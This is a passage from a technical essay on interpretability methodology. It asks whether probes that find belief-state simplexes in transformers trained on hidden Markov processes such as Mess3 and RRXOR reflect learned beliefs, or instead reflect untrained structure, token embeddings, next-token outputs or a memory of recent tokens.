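In the easy setting, the untrained network did about as well as the trained one. The difference of about 0.006 could easily be chance (p = 0.32), so the comparison with shuffled labels is not good evidence that the network learned the transitions. X added the untrained-network control only in a revision, after the original analysis had used shuffled and random labels. The medium setting gives better evidence of learning, because the trained network beat its untrained counterpart for all five seeds, by 0.049 on average.

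The four-token baseline has the lowest error for beliefs and by far the highest for transitions. Regression can weight each past token differently, but clustering weights all four equally, which is presumably why it finds groups that do not match the hidden states. The extraction method can also create structure itself. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen recorded the position of a steadily rotating point first as one of two regions and then as one of three. The second set of records belonged to a more complex class of formal language, although the motion was identical. X's method was given the correct number of hidden states, which makes four-state behaviour easier to find in any network.

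The effects of X's activation swaps in the trained networks also became less specific to the cluster as the tokens revealed less. Swaps between clusters changed the output 27 times as much as swaps within a cluster in the easy setting, 11 times as much in the medium one and 3 times as much in the hard one. In a second test, X replaced the activation at one position with the average for a chosen hidden state and measured how far the output was from what that state would emit. In the medium setting, the right average lowered this distance from 0.385 to 0.188, while the wrong one raised it slightly to 0.394. In the hard setting, the two averages gave nearly the same distance (0.0223 and 0.0228), so the output barely depended on which state the average represented.

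In the easy and medium settings, the network's output depends on something that differs between the clusters. This could be a belief or a record of recent tokens, since activations in different clusters usually follow different recent tokens. The medium setting has the most complete evidence for learned state structure, because training improved the transitions and the edits had specific effects. Even in this setting, training did not improve the recovery of beliefs.

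### Why Mess3 gave a different answer

During training on Mess3, the fractal sharpened and the error in the beliefs recovered by regression fell. Checkpoints with lower prediction loss tended to have lower regression error. Shai and colleagues concluded that the detailed fractal was not a trivial consequence of the architecture or the initial weights.

Checkpoints of one network share a single random starting point, so they cannot show how much untrained networks vary. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) fits linear maps from activations to the correct beliefs for Mess3 and two other processes, using trained networks and, as a control, randomly initialised ones. It reports a high error for the random networks and concludes that training produces the geometry. It also compares the fit to the correct beliefs with a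 fit to the beliefs of the best approximation with a three-token memory, which tests whether the trained activations match a simpler geometry. This comparison is not a history baseline, which would predict the correct beliefs from recent tokens alone.

Training made the beliefs more accurately recoverable on Mess3 but hardly did so in X's experiments. The processes themselves may partly explain this. In Mess3, each move of the hidden state preserves 85 per cent of any difference between two beliefs, before accounting for the next token, so 52 per cent remains after four moves. In X's process, the slowest-fading difference keeps about 65 per cent per move, so 17 per cent remains after four. A short record of tokens therefore approximates the belief better in X's process, and a trained network has less room to improve on that record.

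The amount of training also differs. X used at most 30 passes through 1,200 sequences, while Shai and colleagues trained for a million epochs on freshly generated sequences. Their probe's error works out to less than 1 per cent of the variance in the beliefs, compared with 7.5 per cent in X's easy setting. Their network had four layers and X's had two, but greater depth does not by itself favour the trained network, because it also gives an untrained network more random features.

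The error measures also differ. Shai and colleagues averaged squared distances, whereas KL divergence heavily penalises giving a low probability to a state that is actually likely. Squared error can fall mainly because estimates of common beliefs improve, while a few bad estimates near the edges of the triangle dominate the KL divergence. Reporting both measures for the trained and untrained networks would show whether the disagreement depends on which one is used.

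The last difference is the probe. Shai and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which doesn't penalise large weights, so it can read directions in which the activations hardly vary by giving them very large weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports that this happens in the original Mess3 network. The unpenalised probe had a mean squared error of about 0.0001 and read directions with a variance of about 10^−8. A ridge probe read directions with a variance of about 5, and its error was 0.004, about 40 times larger. Much of the precision in the Mess3 picture therefore comes from directions with very little variance.

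Ordinary least squares can amplify the faint signals in untrained networks as freely as those in trained ones, so the fall in error during training is more impressive than it would be with a stricter probe. A ridge penalty can bias the comparison against the untrained network. If that network's activations are smaller overall, the probe needs larger weights to read them and incurs a larger penalty, so the untrained network may do worse simply because of its scale.

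I would not yet single out one of these explanations, because no experiment has varied them one at a time. Running X's three-way comparison on the Mess3 network would help most, since the existing Mess3 controls don't include a readout of recent tokens.

### Building the control

The simplest untrained control is the same network saved before its first training step, which differs from the trained network only in what training changed. Several untrained networks are needed because random networks vary. If training had no effect, the trained network would outperform all *n* untrained ones with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1 in 6 for five controls and 1 in 20 for nineteen.

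Each untrained network should go through the same analysis as the trained one, with the same sequences, positions and layers. A new probe has to be fitted to each network, because a probe fitted to the trained network would fail on a random one regardless of what the random one's activations encoded. Rescaling the activations to a common variance and choosing each network's regularization penalty on held-out data keep differences in scale from determining the result. The untrained networks' weights should be drawn from the distribution used to initialize the trained network, because the size of the weights affects how fast a recurrent network forgets earlier inputs and how uniform a transformer's attention is.

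Untrained networks can have structured geometry, so it is a mistake to expect the control to show nothing. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) includes an untrained model of identical architecture among its controls and lists no structured geometry as the expected result. Kolen's clusters and X's belief probes both contradict that expectation. The control is useful for measuring how much better the trained network does.

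Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, use null networks to set a threshold. They study networks trained to solve differential equations and use probes to look for physical quantities in the activations. For each of the six equations in the main analysis, they use 20 null networks, 5 untrained and 15 trained on other equations. They run every null network through the same pipeline, including rescaling its activations and choosing its own probe penalty. A network trained on the equation itself passes only if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the null scores.

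Of 25 physical quantities, 16 passed with a linear probe. For the steepness of a shock wave, the probe explained 85 per cent of the variance in the trained network, against a threshold of 42.5 per cent. For the smooth solution of the heat equation, probes were almost perfect on every network, including the untrained ones. The trained heat network had learned to solve its equation to within 0.1 per cent, but the solution was too easy a probe target to distinguish it from an untrained network. The same may be true of X's beliefs. To check their method, Patil and colleagues then registered predictions for three new equations and required probe scores to beat the threshold by 0.05. Of 24 individual tests, 23 passed. They correctly predicted that an easy quantity, the size of the solution, would fail to beat the nulls by that margin.

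For Mess3, the same procedure would give a distribution of belief errors from null networks, and the trained network's error would have to fall below the 5th percentile, since lower is better. With 20 null networks, the one or two lowest errors determine that percentile. The 15 networks trained on other equations also cover only five equations, with three seeds each, so they are less varied than 15 networks trained on different equations would be.

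If beliefs can be recovered more accurately from a trained network than from untrained ones, then training improved the recovery, but it could have done so only by improving the network's memory of recent tokens. Networks trained on different data help test this explanation because they have also learned to use context. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* uses two such controls for a language model trained on text with a hidden variable, which has eight states arranged in a ring and moves only between neighbours. One control was trained on text without the hidden variable. The other was trained on text with the same eight states, where each state lasted just as long but was followed by any of the other seven at random. Tracking the current state also helps the second control predict its text, but that text has no ring to learn, so a ring that appears only in the main model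 must come from the order in which the states follow one another.

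## Simplex shapes from token embeddings and output probabilities

A transformer's inputs and outputs both produce simplex shapes, whether or not the model represents beliefs. At the input, it turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and a small set of embeddings forms the corners of a simplex. At the output, it gives each possible next token a probability, and these probabilities are by definition a point in a simplex. A linear probe on the residual stream can detect either shape.

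### Tokens as corners

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In general, *V* points are the corners of a simplex with *V* − 1 dimensions unless they all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. Mess3 has three tokens, so its token embeddings form a triangle unless they line up exactly.

If the embeddings are random, the triangle is also nearly equilateral. *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (Hall, Marron and Neeman, 2005) shows that for vectors with independent standard normal entries, the distance between any two is about √(2*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. As *d* grows, the typical deviation from that distance stays about the same size, and the angle between the vectors approaches a right angle. Hall and colleagues drew ten sets of three points in 2, 20, 200 and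 20,000 dimensions. The triangles had all sorts of shapes in 2 dimensions but were already fairly close to equilateral in 20. In the 64 dimensions of the Mess3 transformer, the distances would average about 11.3 with a standard deviation of about 1. *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions* (Ahn, Marron and colleagues, 2007) relaxed the original proof's assumption that the entries are almost independent of each other.

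Equal distances matter most for methods that display activations without fitting them to a target, such as principal component analysis. A linear probe doesn't require equal distances because it can stretch any triangle into any other.

A dispute about large language models shows how easily random vectors can be mistaken for meaningful geometry. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represented categories such as kinds of animal by vectors, and found that the categories formed simplexes and similar shapes. They worked with the model's unembedding, a table with one vector per token that the model uses to score possible next tokens. They first rescaled the token vectors to have equal variance in every direction.

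*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the original code with two null models. The first replaced the real categories with five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and these also formed simplexes. The second kept the animal categories but replaced the unembedding with random, untrained vectors, and the shapes still appeared. In the model's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors typically differs from zero by about 0.02, so a few category vectors are nearly perpendicular whatever they represent.

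The original team posted a reply under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. They defended a related finding, that vectors for broad and narrow categories are perpendicular. When they estimated the vectors from separate portions of the data, the vectors stayed perpendicular in the real unembedding but not in a shuffled baseline. For the simplexes, they argued that the tokens of each category should, in theory, cluster at the corners. This is a better test, because random vectors also form corners, but a category's tokens would not be expected to cluster there.

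### What the current token explains in Mess3

Tokens and states are unusually easy to confuse in Mess3 because it has three of each, and each state emits one particular token 85 per cent of the time. A triangle with corners labelled A, B and C could therefore represent either the tokens or the states.

The best prediction a probe can make from the current token alone is the average belief after that token, which is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after an A and the equivalent after a B or C. These three points each lie 77.5 per cent of the way from the centre of the triangle to a corner. When sequences are weighted by their probability under Mess3, the points account for about 81 per cent of the variance in the beliefs after four tokens. A probe can achieve this on an untrained network, because the current token's embedding goes straight into the residual stream.

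Two controls measure this contribution. The first is a probe on the embeddings alone, before the first layer. The second is a current-token baseline, which looks up the average belief for each token and uses no network. With three tokens in 64 dimensions, they give the same result. With more tokens than dimensions they can differ, because a probe can no longer set the value for each embedding independently.

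A stricter version fits and scores the probe separately within each group of histories that end in the same token. The current token is constant within a group, so it can't explain any of the remaining variation. A Mess3 probe that explains 90 per cent of the variance overall may explain only about 48 per cent within these three groups, because most of the variance lies between them.

On Mess3, Shai and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 0.0004, far below the current-token baseline of about 0.03. The recovered picture also has detail inside each of its three main parts, whereas a current-token readout would put a single point in each. Their network therefore carried information about earlier tokens, though that information could be a record of the last few tokens.

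The triangle formed by trained embeddings may not be an accident. Piotrowski and colleagues predict the embedding vectors from the equations for optimal prediction, adjusted for what attention can compute. But Mess3 is a poor process for testing that part of the theory by eye. It treats its three tokens alike, so the embeddings in a symmetrical solution would form an equilateral triangle, and random vectors would form a roughly equilateral one too.

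### The belief fractal in the output probabilities

At the output end, the problem is harder to avoid. To predict the next token of Mess3, an ideal observer starts from the current belief and allows for a possible change of state. This step keeps 0.85 of any deviation from a uniform belief (the 0.9 chance of staying minus the 0.05 chance of moving to a particular other state). The observer then allows for unreliable emissions, which by the same reasoning keeps 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775 of what is left. (It is a coincidence that 0.85 appears in both steps.) If *b* is the belief in a state and *p* is the probability that the next token is that state's own, then

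*p* − 1/3 = 0.85 × 0.775 × (*b* − 1/3) ≈ 0.659 × (*b* − 1/3).

| Tokens seen | Belief in A, B, C | Probability that the next token is A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| A | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) | (0.674, 0.163, 0.163) |
| A, A | (0.975, 0.013, 0.013) | (0.756, 0.122, 0.122) |
| A, B | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) | (0.348, 0.504, 0.148) |

The correct output probabilities for Mess3 form a copy of the belief geometry, shrunk toward the centre to about two thirds of its size, with the same orientation and the same holes. Anything that predicts Mess3 accurately must therefore produce the belief fractal in its output probabilities, even a lookup table of long token sequences that doesn't represent hidden states.

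A commenter on the original forum post by Shai and colleagues noted that an invertible linear map connects beliefs and next-token probabilities in Mess3. The two differ only in scale, so a probe that finds beliefs in a Mess3 network is equivalent to one that finds next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues had stressed in the post that belief states "are not the next token probabilities", which is true of their worked example, the Zero-One-Random process, where different beliefs can give the same prediction.

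*towards understanding the representation of belief state*, a blog post that reproduces the Mess3 experiment, derives the same relationship in matrix form. The matrix that turns beliefs into predictions has a determinant of (3α − 1)²(1 − 3*x*)²/4, where α is the probability that a state emits its own token and *x* is the probability of moving to a particular other state. At α = 0.85 and *x* = 0.05 this is about 0.434, the square of 0.659. The determinant is zero only when α or *x* is one third. The post concludes that a well-trained network should have the fractal in its final activations, and counts the fractal as evidence against the view that transformers are "stochastic parrots". The derivation weakens that evidence, because a model that had learned only the token statistics, if accurately enough, would have the same fractal in its output.

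An untrained control can't show whether a probe is finding beliefs or only next-token predictions, because an untrained network doesn't predict accurately. Training brings the predictions closer to the correct ones, which contain a shrunken copy of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues found that lower prediction loss on Mess3 correlates with lower probe error, but we should expect that from the output alone. They also found the Mess3 geometry in individual layers before the last, but those layers could already be building up the next-token prediction.

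### Logits and probabilities

Beliefs in Mess3 are a linear function of the output probabilities, but a linear probe on the residual stream gets access to something closer to the logarithms of those probabilities. After the last layer, the network normalises the activation vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, which gives one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so each logit equals the logarithm of its token's probability plus a constant shared by all the tokens.

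The blog post argues that the geometry should survive because softmax is invertible once the shared constant is fixed. Invertibility preserves the information, but an invertible function can still distort a shape nonlinearly, and a linear probe can't undo that distortion.

For Mess3, the bend is slight. Over all three-token sequences, the best linear probe given only an ideal predictor's exact logits explains about 99 per cent of the variance in the beliefs if sequences are weighted by frequency, and about 98 per cent if they are weighted equally. It does worst when the belief is split mainly between two states. After A, A and B, the correct belief is (0.540, 0.423, 0.037), while the probe gives (0.574, 0.482, −0.056), which includes a negative probability. A plot of the probe's outputs would still look like a slightly warped version of the fractal.

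The mean squared error of this logit-only readout is between 0.001 and 0.002. Comparison with published errors is rough, because those cover sequences of up to ten tokens. Emneby and colleagues' ridge probe had an error of 0.004, which is higher than exact logits would give, so the output could account for everything that probe recovered. Shai and colleagues' ordinary least squares fit had an error of 0.0004, which is lower than the logits allow, so the extra precision must come from something else in the activations, probably in large part the faint directions that Emneby and colleagues identified.

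Logits also complicate the experiment in which Shai and colleagues merged five hidden processes into one stream of tokens. At each step, three of the processes emit one of three sub-tokens and two emit one of four, and each combination of five sub-tokens has its own token. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of five terms, one per process. Each process with three sub-tokens adds up to two directions of variation to the logits, and each process with four adds up to three, for at most 12 in total. The directions for different processes are perpendicular in logit space.

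Shai and colleagues predicted that a network tracking each process separately would need only 10 dimensions, against 242 for one that tracked every joint combination of states. In the trained network, about 10 dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. At the last layer, however, the need for accurate logits would by itself favour a low-dimensional arrangement with separate directions for each process. They note that each process's belief corresponds one-to-one with its next sub-token probabilities, and they ask only how the network arranges this information. They also found that networks begin with separate representations even when the processes are not truly separable. This result is more informative because accurate logits for such data do not split neatly into five terms, so the output cannot explain the separation.

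Output probabilities may influence activation geometry well beyond Mess3. *All or None* (2024) shows that, under suitable conditions, if one language model has certain linear properties, every model with the same next-token probabilities has them too. Finding such a property in a network is therefore evidence about the predictions it has learned, but can't distinguish between different ways of computing them.

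### RRXOR separates beliefs from predictions

Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a process in which different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction. The random-random-XOR process, or RRXOR, repeatedly emits two new random bits followed by their XOR, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. It has five hidden states: a new cycle is about to start, the first bit was 0, the first bit was 1, the next token must be 0, or the next token must be 1. An observer who joins midway has to infer the position in the cycle from the tokens, and can hold 36 distinct beliefs.

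In the first three states, the next bit is a coin flip. Only the last two affect the prediction, so

probability that the next token is 1 = ½ + ½ × (belief that a 1 is due − belief that a 0 is due).

The beliefs occupy a four-dimensional simplex, but the next-token prediction is a single number. An observer certain that the first bit was 0 and one certain that it was 1 make the same prediction about the next token but disagree about the token after that. The token embeddings can't produce the geometry either, because two tokens give only two points.

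Shai and colleagues used linear regression to recover the RRXOR beliefs, then measured the distance between every pair of belief states in the result. These distances matched those in the correct belief geometry with an R² of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. This shows that the recovered geometry is not just that of the next-token predictions. It doesn't mean that the network lacked the predictions, because the regression was fitted to the beliefs, which favours a match with the belief geometry. A probe fitted to the predictions would probably find them.

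This is stronger evidence than the Mess3 fractal because accurate prediction does not guarantee it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly without a linear arrangement of beliefs, and a trained network could have ended up with a similar solution.

No single layer contained the RRXOR geometry. It appeared only when the researchers concatenated the activations from all the layers. They explain that the final layer needs only information relevant to the next token, so the network can drop distinctions there that matter only for later tokens. Those distinctions remain useful in earlier layers because attention at later positions reads from those layers.

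### What concatenation adds

Joining four layers of 64 numbers gives the probe 256 numbers per input, and therefore four times as many weights to fit for each probability in the belief than a single layer would. There are only 2,046 binary sequences of one to ten tokens, and RRXOR can't produce all of them. If the 256 numbers were random, a least-squares probe would explain at least an eighth of the variance in any target on the sequences used to fit it, compared with about 3 per cent for 64 random numbers. Testing the probe on held-out sequences would reveal this kind of fit. Shai and colleagues describe held-out and shuffled-belief controls only for Mess3, although they do report that the RRXOR probe's error fell along with the prediction loss during training.

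A probe on concatenated activations can also weight each layer's update separately, because subtracting one layer's activations from the next isolates the update between them. This lets it recover information that later layers have overwritten. The probe can combine nonlinear features from several layers too, which may approximate a belief that the network itself never computes. No component of the transformer reads the concatenated vector at a single position, so a good fit shows that the information exists somewhere across the layers, but not that the network ever represents the belief simplex in one place.

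An untrained RRXOR network with the same 256 numbers per input would be a useful control. Another would be to fit random subsets of 64 numbers from the joined vector, which would help separate the benefit of using several layers from the benefit of using more numbers.

### Choosing a process that can tell them apart

A vocabulary whose size differs from the number of hidden states removes the visual coincidence seen in Mess3. But if there are more tokens than states, a linear map can still place the token embeddings at any positions, including the corners of the belief simplex, as long as the residual stream has enough dimensions. X's processes have this weakness, with six tokens and four states.

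The merged processes have a vocabulary of 432 tokens and a start marker, and nothing about a token indicates which five sub-tokens it stands for. If all the tokens were equally common, a probe on random embeddings with the main experiment's 120 dimensions would explain about 28 per cent of the variance in any property of the tokens. Shai and colleagues also trained a network with 480 dimensions, which is enough for a probe to give every token its own value. Such a probe could read all five sub-tokens from untrained embeddings and draw a triangle for each copy of Mess3. The number of dimensions the activations occupy is a better guide here, because random embeddings would spread over hundreds of dimensions instead of about ten.

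Using a process with more hidden states than tokens helps distinguish belief geometry from the geometry of token embeddings and next-token probabilities. There are then too few token embeddings to form the corners of the full belief simplex, and the next-token probabilities have too few dimensions to represent every belief distinctly. The commenter who pointed out the equivalence in Mess3 suggested using such a process, and RRXOR qualifies, with five states and two tokens. Different beliefs can also give the same next-token probabilities when the vocabulary is larger, for example when two states emit tokens with the same probabilities but lead to different futures.

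When different beliefs can give identical next-token predictions, the most direct test uses only histories that share the same prediction. If a probe separates their beliefs on held-out sequences, the next-token output can't be the source of that separation. A similar test subtracts the part of the beliefs that is linearly predictable from the next-token probabilities, then probes for the remainder. This test can't be run on Mess3, where nothing remains, but it can be run on RRXOR, where three of the four dimensions remain.

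These tests need a known hidden process, which natural text doesn't provide. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations form simplexes, and checked whether text near different corners led to different next-token predictions. In all 13 candidate groups, predictions differed more across corners than within them, by a factor of 1.02 to 1.99. But three random groups of features that had passed the same geometric screening had ratios of 1.11 to 1.33, higher than those of some candidates. Levinson therefore treated the check as a sanity test and not as evidence of beliefs.

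Comparing belief states that share a next-token prediction rules out only the next-token output as an explanation for the geometry. Two RRXOR histories with the same prediction but different beliefs must also contain different tokens, so a network that only stored its recent input could still represent them differently.

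## Finite Markov order and the short-window explanation

A network that stored only its last few tokens could imitate belief tracking, but how well depends on the process. For some processes those tokens contain everything an ideal observer knows, and for many others they contain nearly everything.

### When three tokens are enough

The Markov order of a process is the smallest number of recent tokens that predict the future as well as the entire past does. An observer synchronises when it becomes certain of the hidden state. In the Zero-One-Random process, the current state and the next token always determine the next state, and no two states have the same future. For processes with these two properties, *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) shows that the number of tokens needed to guarantee synchronisation equals the Markov order.

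The Zero-One-Random process emits a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit, then repeats. Suppose an observer joins midway and sees 1 and then 0. The 1 may have been the fixed 1 and the 0 the random bit, in which case the fixed 0 comes next. Or the 1 may have been the random bit and the 0 the fixed 0, in which case the fixed 1 comes next. Both are equally likely, so two tokens are not always enough, but the next token settles the question. Every three-token word that the process can emit identifies the state:

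| Last three tokens | What comes next |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 or 0, 1, 1 | the fixed 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 0 | the fixed 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 or 1, 0, 1 | the random bit |

The Markov order is therefore 3. Of the seven beliefs an observer can hold, four occur only before the third token. The other three are the corners of the triangle, and a lookup table with six entries reproduces them exactly. If a probe finds those three corners in a network, the network may be tracking beliefs or may only be storing the last three tokens.

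*The Many Roads to Synchrony* (James, Mahoney and colleagues, 2010) gives a general way to find the Markov order. The method lists the states that remain possible after each token and draws arrows from each list to the lists that can follow it. The order is the length of the longest path to a list with a single state. If a path can loop before it gets there, some sequence of tokens can postpone synchronisation forever, and the order is infinite. The order depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. The paper also surveys small processes exhaustively and finds that most have infinite order.

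### RRXOR and Mess3 have infinite order

RRXOR has such a loop. Each cycle consists of two random bits and their XOR, so it always contains an even number of 1s. An observer who doesn't know where the cycles begin has three possible alignments to consider, and can reject one when it would require a cycle with an odd number of 1s. A run of 0s of any length is consistent with all three.

Such runs are rare. By a direct count, the observer has about a 69 per cent chance of having synchronised after ten tokens, and the remaining uncertainty roughly halves with every three further tokens. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* likewise finds that estimates of RRXOR's randomness converge exponentially as block length grows but never become exact. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) finds that 31 of the 36 beliefs in RRXOR's geometry occur only before synchronisation,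 so most of the geometry comes from observers who are still working out their position in the cycle.

In Mess3 the observer never synchronises, because every state can emit every token. Each token's update is also reversible, so two different beliefs stay different after any number of shared tokens. Different beliefs about Mess3 always give different predictions, so no finite number of recent tokens is enough to determine the prediction exactly.

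### How much the older tokens matter

Infinite order rules out a perfect lookup table but not a very good one. If an observer of Mess3 gives state A a probability *b* and then sees token A, the new probability is

0.85*p* ÷ (0.85*p* + 0.075(1 − *p*)), where *p* = 0.05 + 0.85*b*.

Setting *b* to 0 and then to 1 gives 0.374 and 0.990. The belief in A after a final A lies between these limits, whatever came earlier. Putting them back into the formula gives the limits after two As, and the full update rule gives the limits for other endings.

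| Last tokens | Lowest belief in A | Highest belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.374 | 0.990 |
| A, A | 0.868 | 0.989 |
| A, A, A | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| B, A | 0.393 | 0.934 |
| B, B, A | 0.395 | 0.664 |
| A, B, A | 0.547 | 0.929 |

The observer's belief settles quickly when the most recent tokens match, but when they conflict, the observer needs earlier tokens to decide which one was the outlier. Mess3 tends to repeat tokens, so conflicts are less common and a short window approximates the belief well on average.

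We can calculate how closely a table based on the last *k* tokens can match the full beliefs. The best table assigns each window the belief of an observer who started watching *k* tokens ago. This belief is the average of the full beliefs over all pasts that end in that window, so it minimises squared error. For long Mess3 sequences, weighted by their probability, the results are approximately as follows.

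| Tokens in window | Table entries | Variance in beliefs explained | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 80% | 0.032 |
| 2 | 9 | 93% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 27 | 98.5% | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 81 | 99.5% | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 243 | 99.9% | 0.0002 |

A plot of the five-token table would show 243 points in nested clusters around the central hole. At the size of a printed figure, it would be hard to distinguish from the fractal.

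### Exponential forgetting

Mess3 is typical of a large class of processes in which the belief state, which statisticians call the filter, loses its dependence on the initial belief. In *Loss of memory of hidden Markov models and Lyapunov exponents*, Collet and Leonardi (2009) consider two observers of an HMM who start with different beliefs and see the same tokens. They prove that if every state can move to every other state and emit every token, the gap between the observers' beliefs almost surely shrinks at least exponentially.

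The rate comes from multiplying the update matrices for the observed tokens. The product shrinks at an average logarithmic rate λ₁ along its slowest-shrinking direction and at a faster rate λ₂ along the next. Normalising the belief cancels the shrinkage they share, so the gap changes like exp((λ₂ − λ₁)*n*) after *n* tokens, where λ₂ − λ₁ is negative. Collet and Leonardi also show that, if the transition matrix is invertible, the rate is finite and some pairs of starting states attain it. Mess3 meets all these conditions, so the influence of the observer's starting belief decays exponentially but never disappears completely.

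Typical forgetting can be much faster than the worst case. The log-odds distance between beliefs *x* and *y* is the logarithm of the largest ratio *xᵢ*/*yᵢ* divided by the smallest. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017) uses the same definition. After one shared Mess3 token, this distance is at most 5.78. If each further token multiplied it by the worst-case factor of 17/19, it could still be 2.1 after ten tokens, and the odds between two states could differ about eightfold. Yet the average error of a five-token table is already tiny.

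RRXOR does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, and some of its histories affect predictions indefinitely. For example, ten 0s and the sequence of a 0, a 1 and then eight 0s share their last eight tokens but give different predictions. In the second sequence, the blocks 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0 each contain a single 1, which rules out two of the three alignments and leaves one in which the observer knows that the next token is a 0. After ten 0s, the probability of another 0 is only 0.6.

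Low prediction loss is weak evidence that a network tracks beliefs, because short windows often predict well. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) prove that for any HMM with *n* hidden states, the last (log *n*)/ε tokens predict the next one with an average KL divergence of at most ε from the ideal prediction. This holds even for processes whose dependence on the distant past never fades. Whenever the window predicts badly, the next token provides information about the past, and there are at most log *n* nats of relevant information in total. The guarantee is very loose for Mess3, where it requires about 110 tokens for an error of 0.01 nats. Sharan and colleagues see the result partly as a warning that average error can hide a failure to use long-range dependencies.

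### A network that stores tokens

The short-window explanation is that the network stores recent tokens and the probe computes the belief from them. To reproduce a lookup table, a linear probe needs features that respond to combinations of tokens, not just individual tokens. In a weak version of the explanation, the network stores only raw tokens, while in a stronger version it also computes many combinations of them.

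Transformers trained on HMM data store recent tokens. Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, trained a 16-layer transformer on sequences from a mixture of HMMs, then tried to recover from each layer the tokens 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 places back. Accuracy was lower for more distant tokens. At each distance, it rose and then fell across the layers, peaking in later layers for more distant tokens. The network seems to collect information about nearby tokens first, then about more distant ones, and later to discard some of it.

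Hao and colleagues also prove that a transformer can approximate an HMM's predictions from a fixed window if different beliefs produce sufficiently different token probabilities. Their construction gathers the window in the lower layers and predicts from it in the upper ones. The short-window explanation is therefore feasible, but the recovery experiment doesn't show that the trained network predicts this way.

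A table of windows needs a lot of storage when forgetting is slow. Marzen and Crutchfield compare such a table with a division of the belief simplex into small boxes. The table's error falls exponentially with window length, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially. This decay in error can be arbitrarily slow, even for a small HMM, so the table may need an enormous number of entries. The number of boxes depends instead on the fractal dimension of the belief set, which is limited by the number of hidden states.

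### Same ending, different beliefs

The most direct test compares histories that share their last *k* tokens but lead to different beliefs. A record of those *k* tokens is identical for both histories, so no readout of it can separate them. Endings with conflicting tokens work best. Take these two Mess3 sequences:

- A, A, A, A, A, **A, B, A, B, A**
- B, B, B, B, B, **A, B, A, B, A**

The last five tokens match, yet the belief in A is 0.88 after the first sequence and 0.64 after the second. Only about one in 900 five-token windows has this ending, so a network could handle it badly and still have a very low average error. If a probe fitted to other sequences recovers the difference, the activations contain information from more than five tokens back, though a window of six or more tokens could still account for them. In RRXOR, a similar test can use the two sequences that end in eight 0s.

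Success in this test depends on the size and direction of the difference. A network that retained a little information about the early tokens would separate the two activations slightly, whereas the belief update predicts a gap of 0.24 in the belief in A.

### Different endings, similar beliefs

The reverse test uses histories whose recent tokens differ but whose beliefs are nearly the same. In Mess3, the sequence A, A, A, B gives the belief (0.567, 0.398, 0.035), and A, B, B, A gives (0.542, 0.427, 0.031). The distance between these points is less than 3% of the triangle's side length, although the sequences differ at each of the last three positions. In the Zero-One-Random process, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1 lead to exactly the same belief.

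A network that stored only beliefs would have nearly identical activations for both members of each pair, while one that stored tokens would have distinct activations. The comparison has to use the activations themselves, because a probe fitted to the beliefs would give nearly the same output for both members whenever it fitted well, even if it computed that output from a record of the tokens.

If the activations coincide, the network is very unlikely to be storing a record of the tokens. If they differ, the network may represent both a belief and some of the tokens. This is likely in a transformer, at least for the current token. Measuring the separation between the activations at each layer would show whether token information fades as the belief becomes easier to recover.

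### Probe error and window length

A *k*-token table is the best possible readout of a *k*-token record, so its error is the lowest possible under the short-window explanation. If a probe has a lower error on the same held-out sequences, its activations must contain information from before the last *k* tokens. The comparison should cover a range of window lengths, since a single baseline, such as the four-token readout that did at least as well as X's trained networks, tests only one length.

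For Mess3, Shai and colleagues reported an error of 0.0004, which falls between the errors of the four-token and five-token tables. They weighted every possible sequence equally, which makes conflicting tokens more common and raises the tables' errors, so a table would need a longer window to match their result. Their network therefore carried information from more than four tokens back. A record of the last three or four tokens could match the 0.004 error of Emneby and colleagues' ridge probe, depending on how the sequences are weighted. Much of the evidence for a longer memory in this network therefore comes from the faint directions that the ridge probe ignored.

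Longer training does not necessarily bring the error to zero. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 with the same process parameters for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues. The probe error kept falling, roughly as a power law. In one network trained for 100 million steps, it eventually rose and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact belief, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network may converge to a nearby approximation that it can compute.

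That approximation could be a window of recent tokens, but the error curve alone isn't enough to tell. The pattern of errors would be more informative, because a five-token window would give the same value for the two beliefs of 0.88 and 0.64, while an imprecise version of the full update would keep them apart.

### Processes that forget slowly

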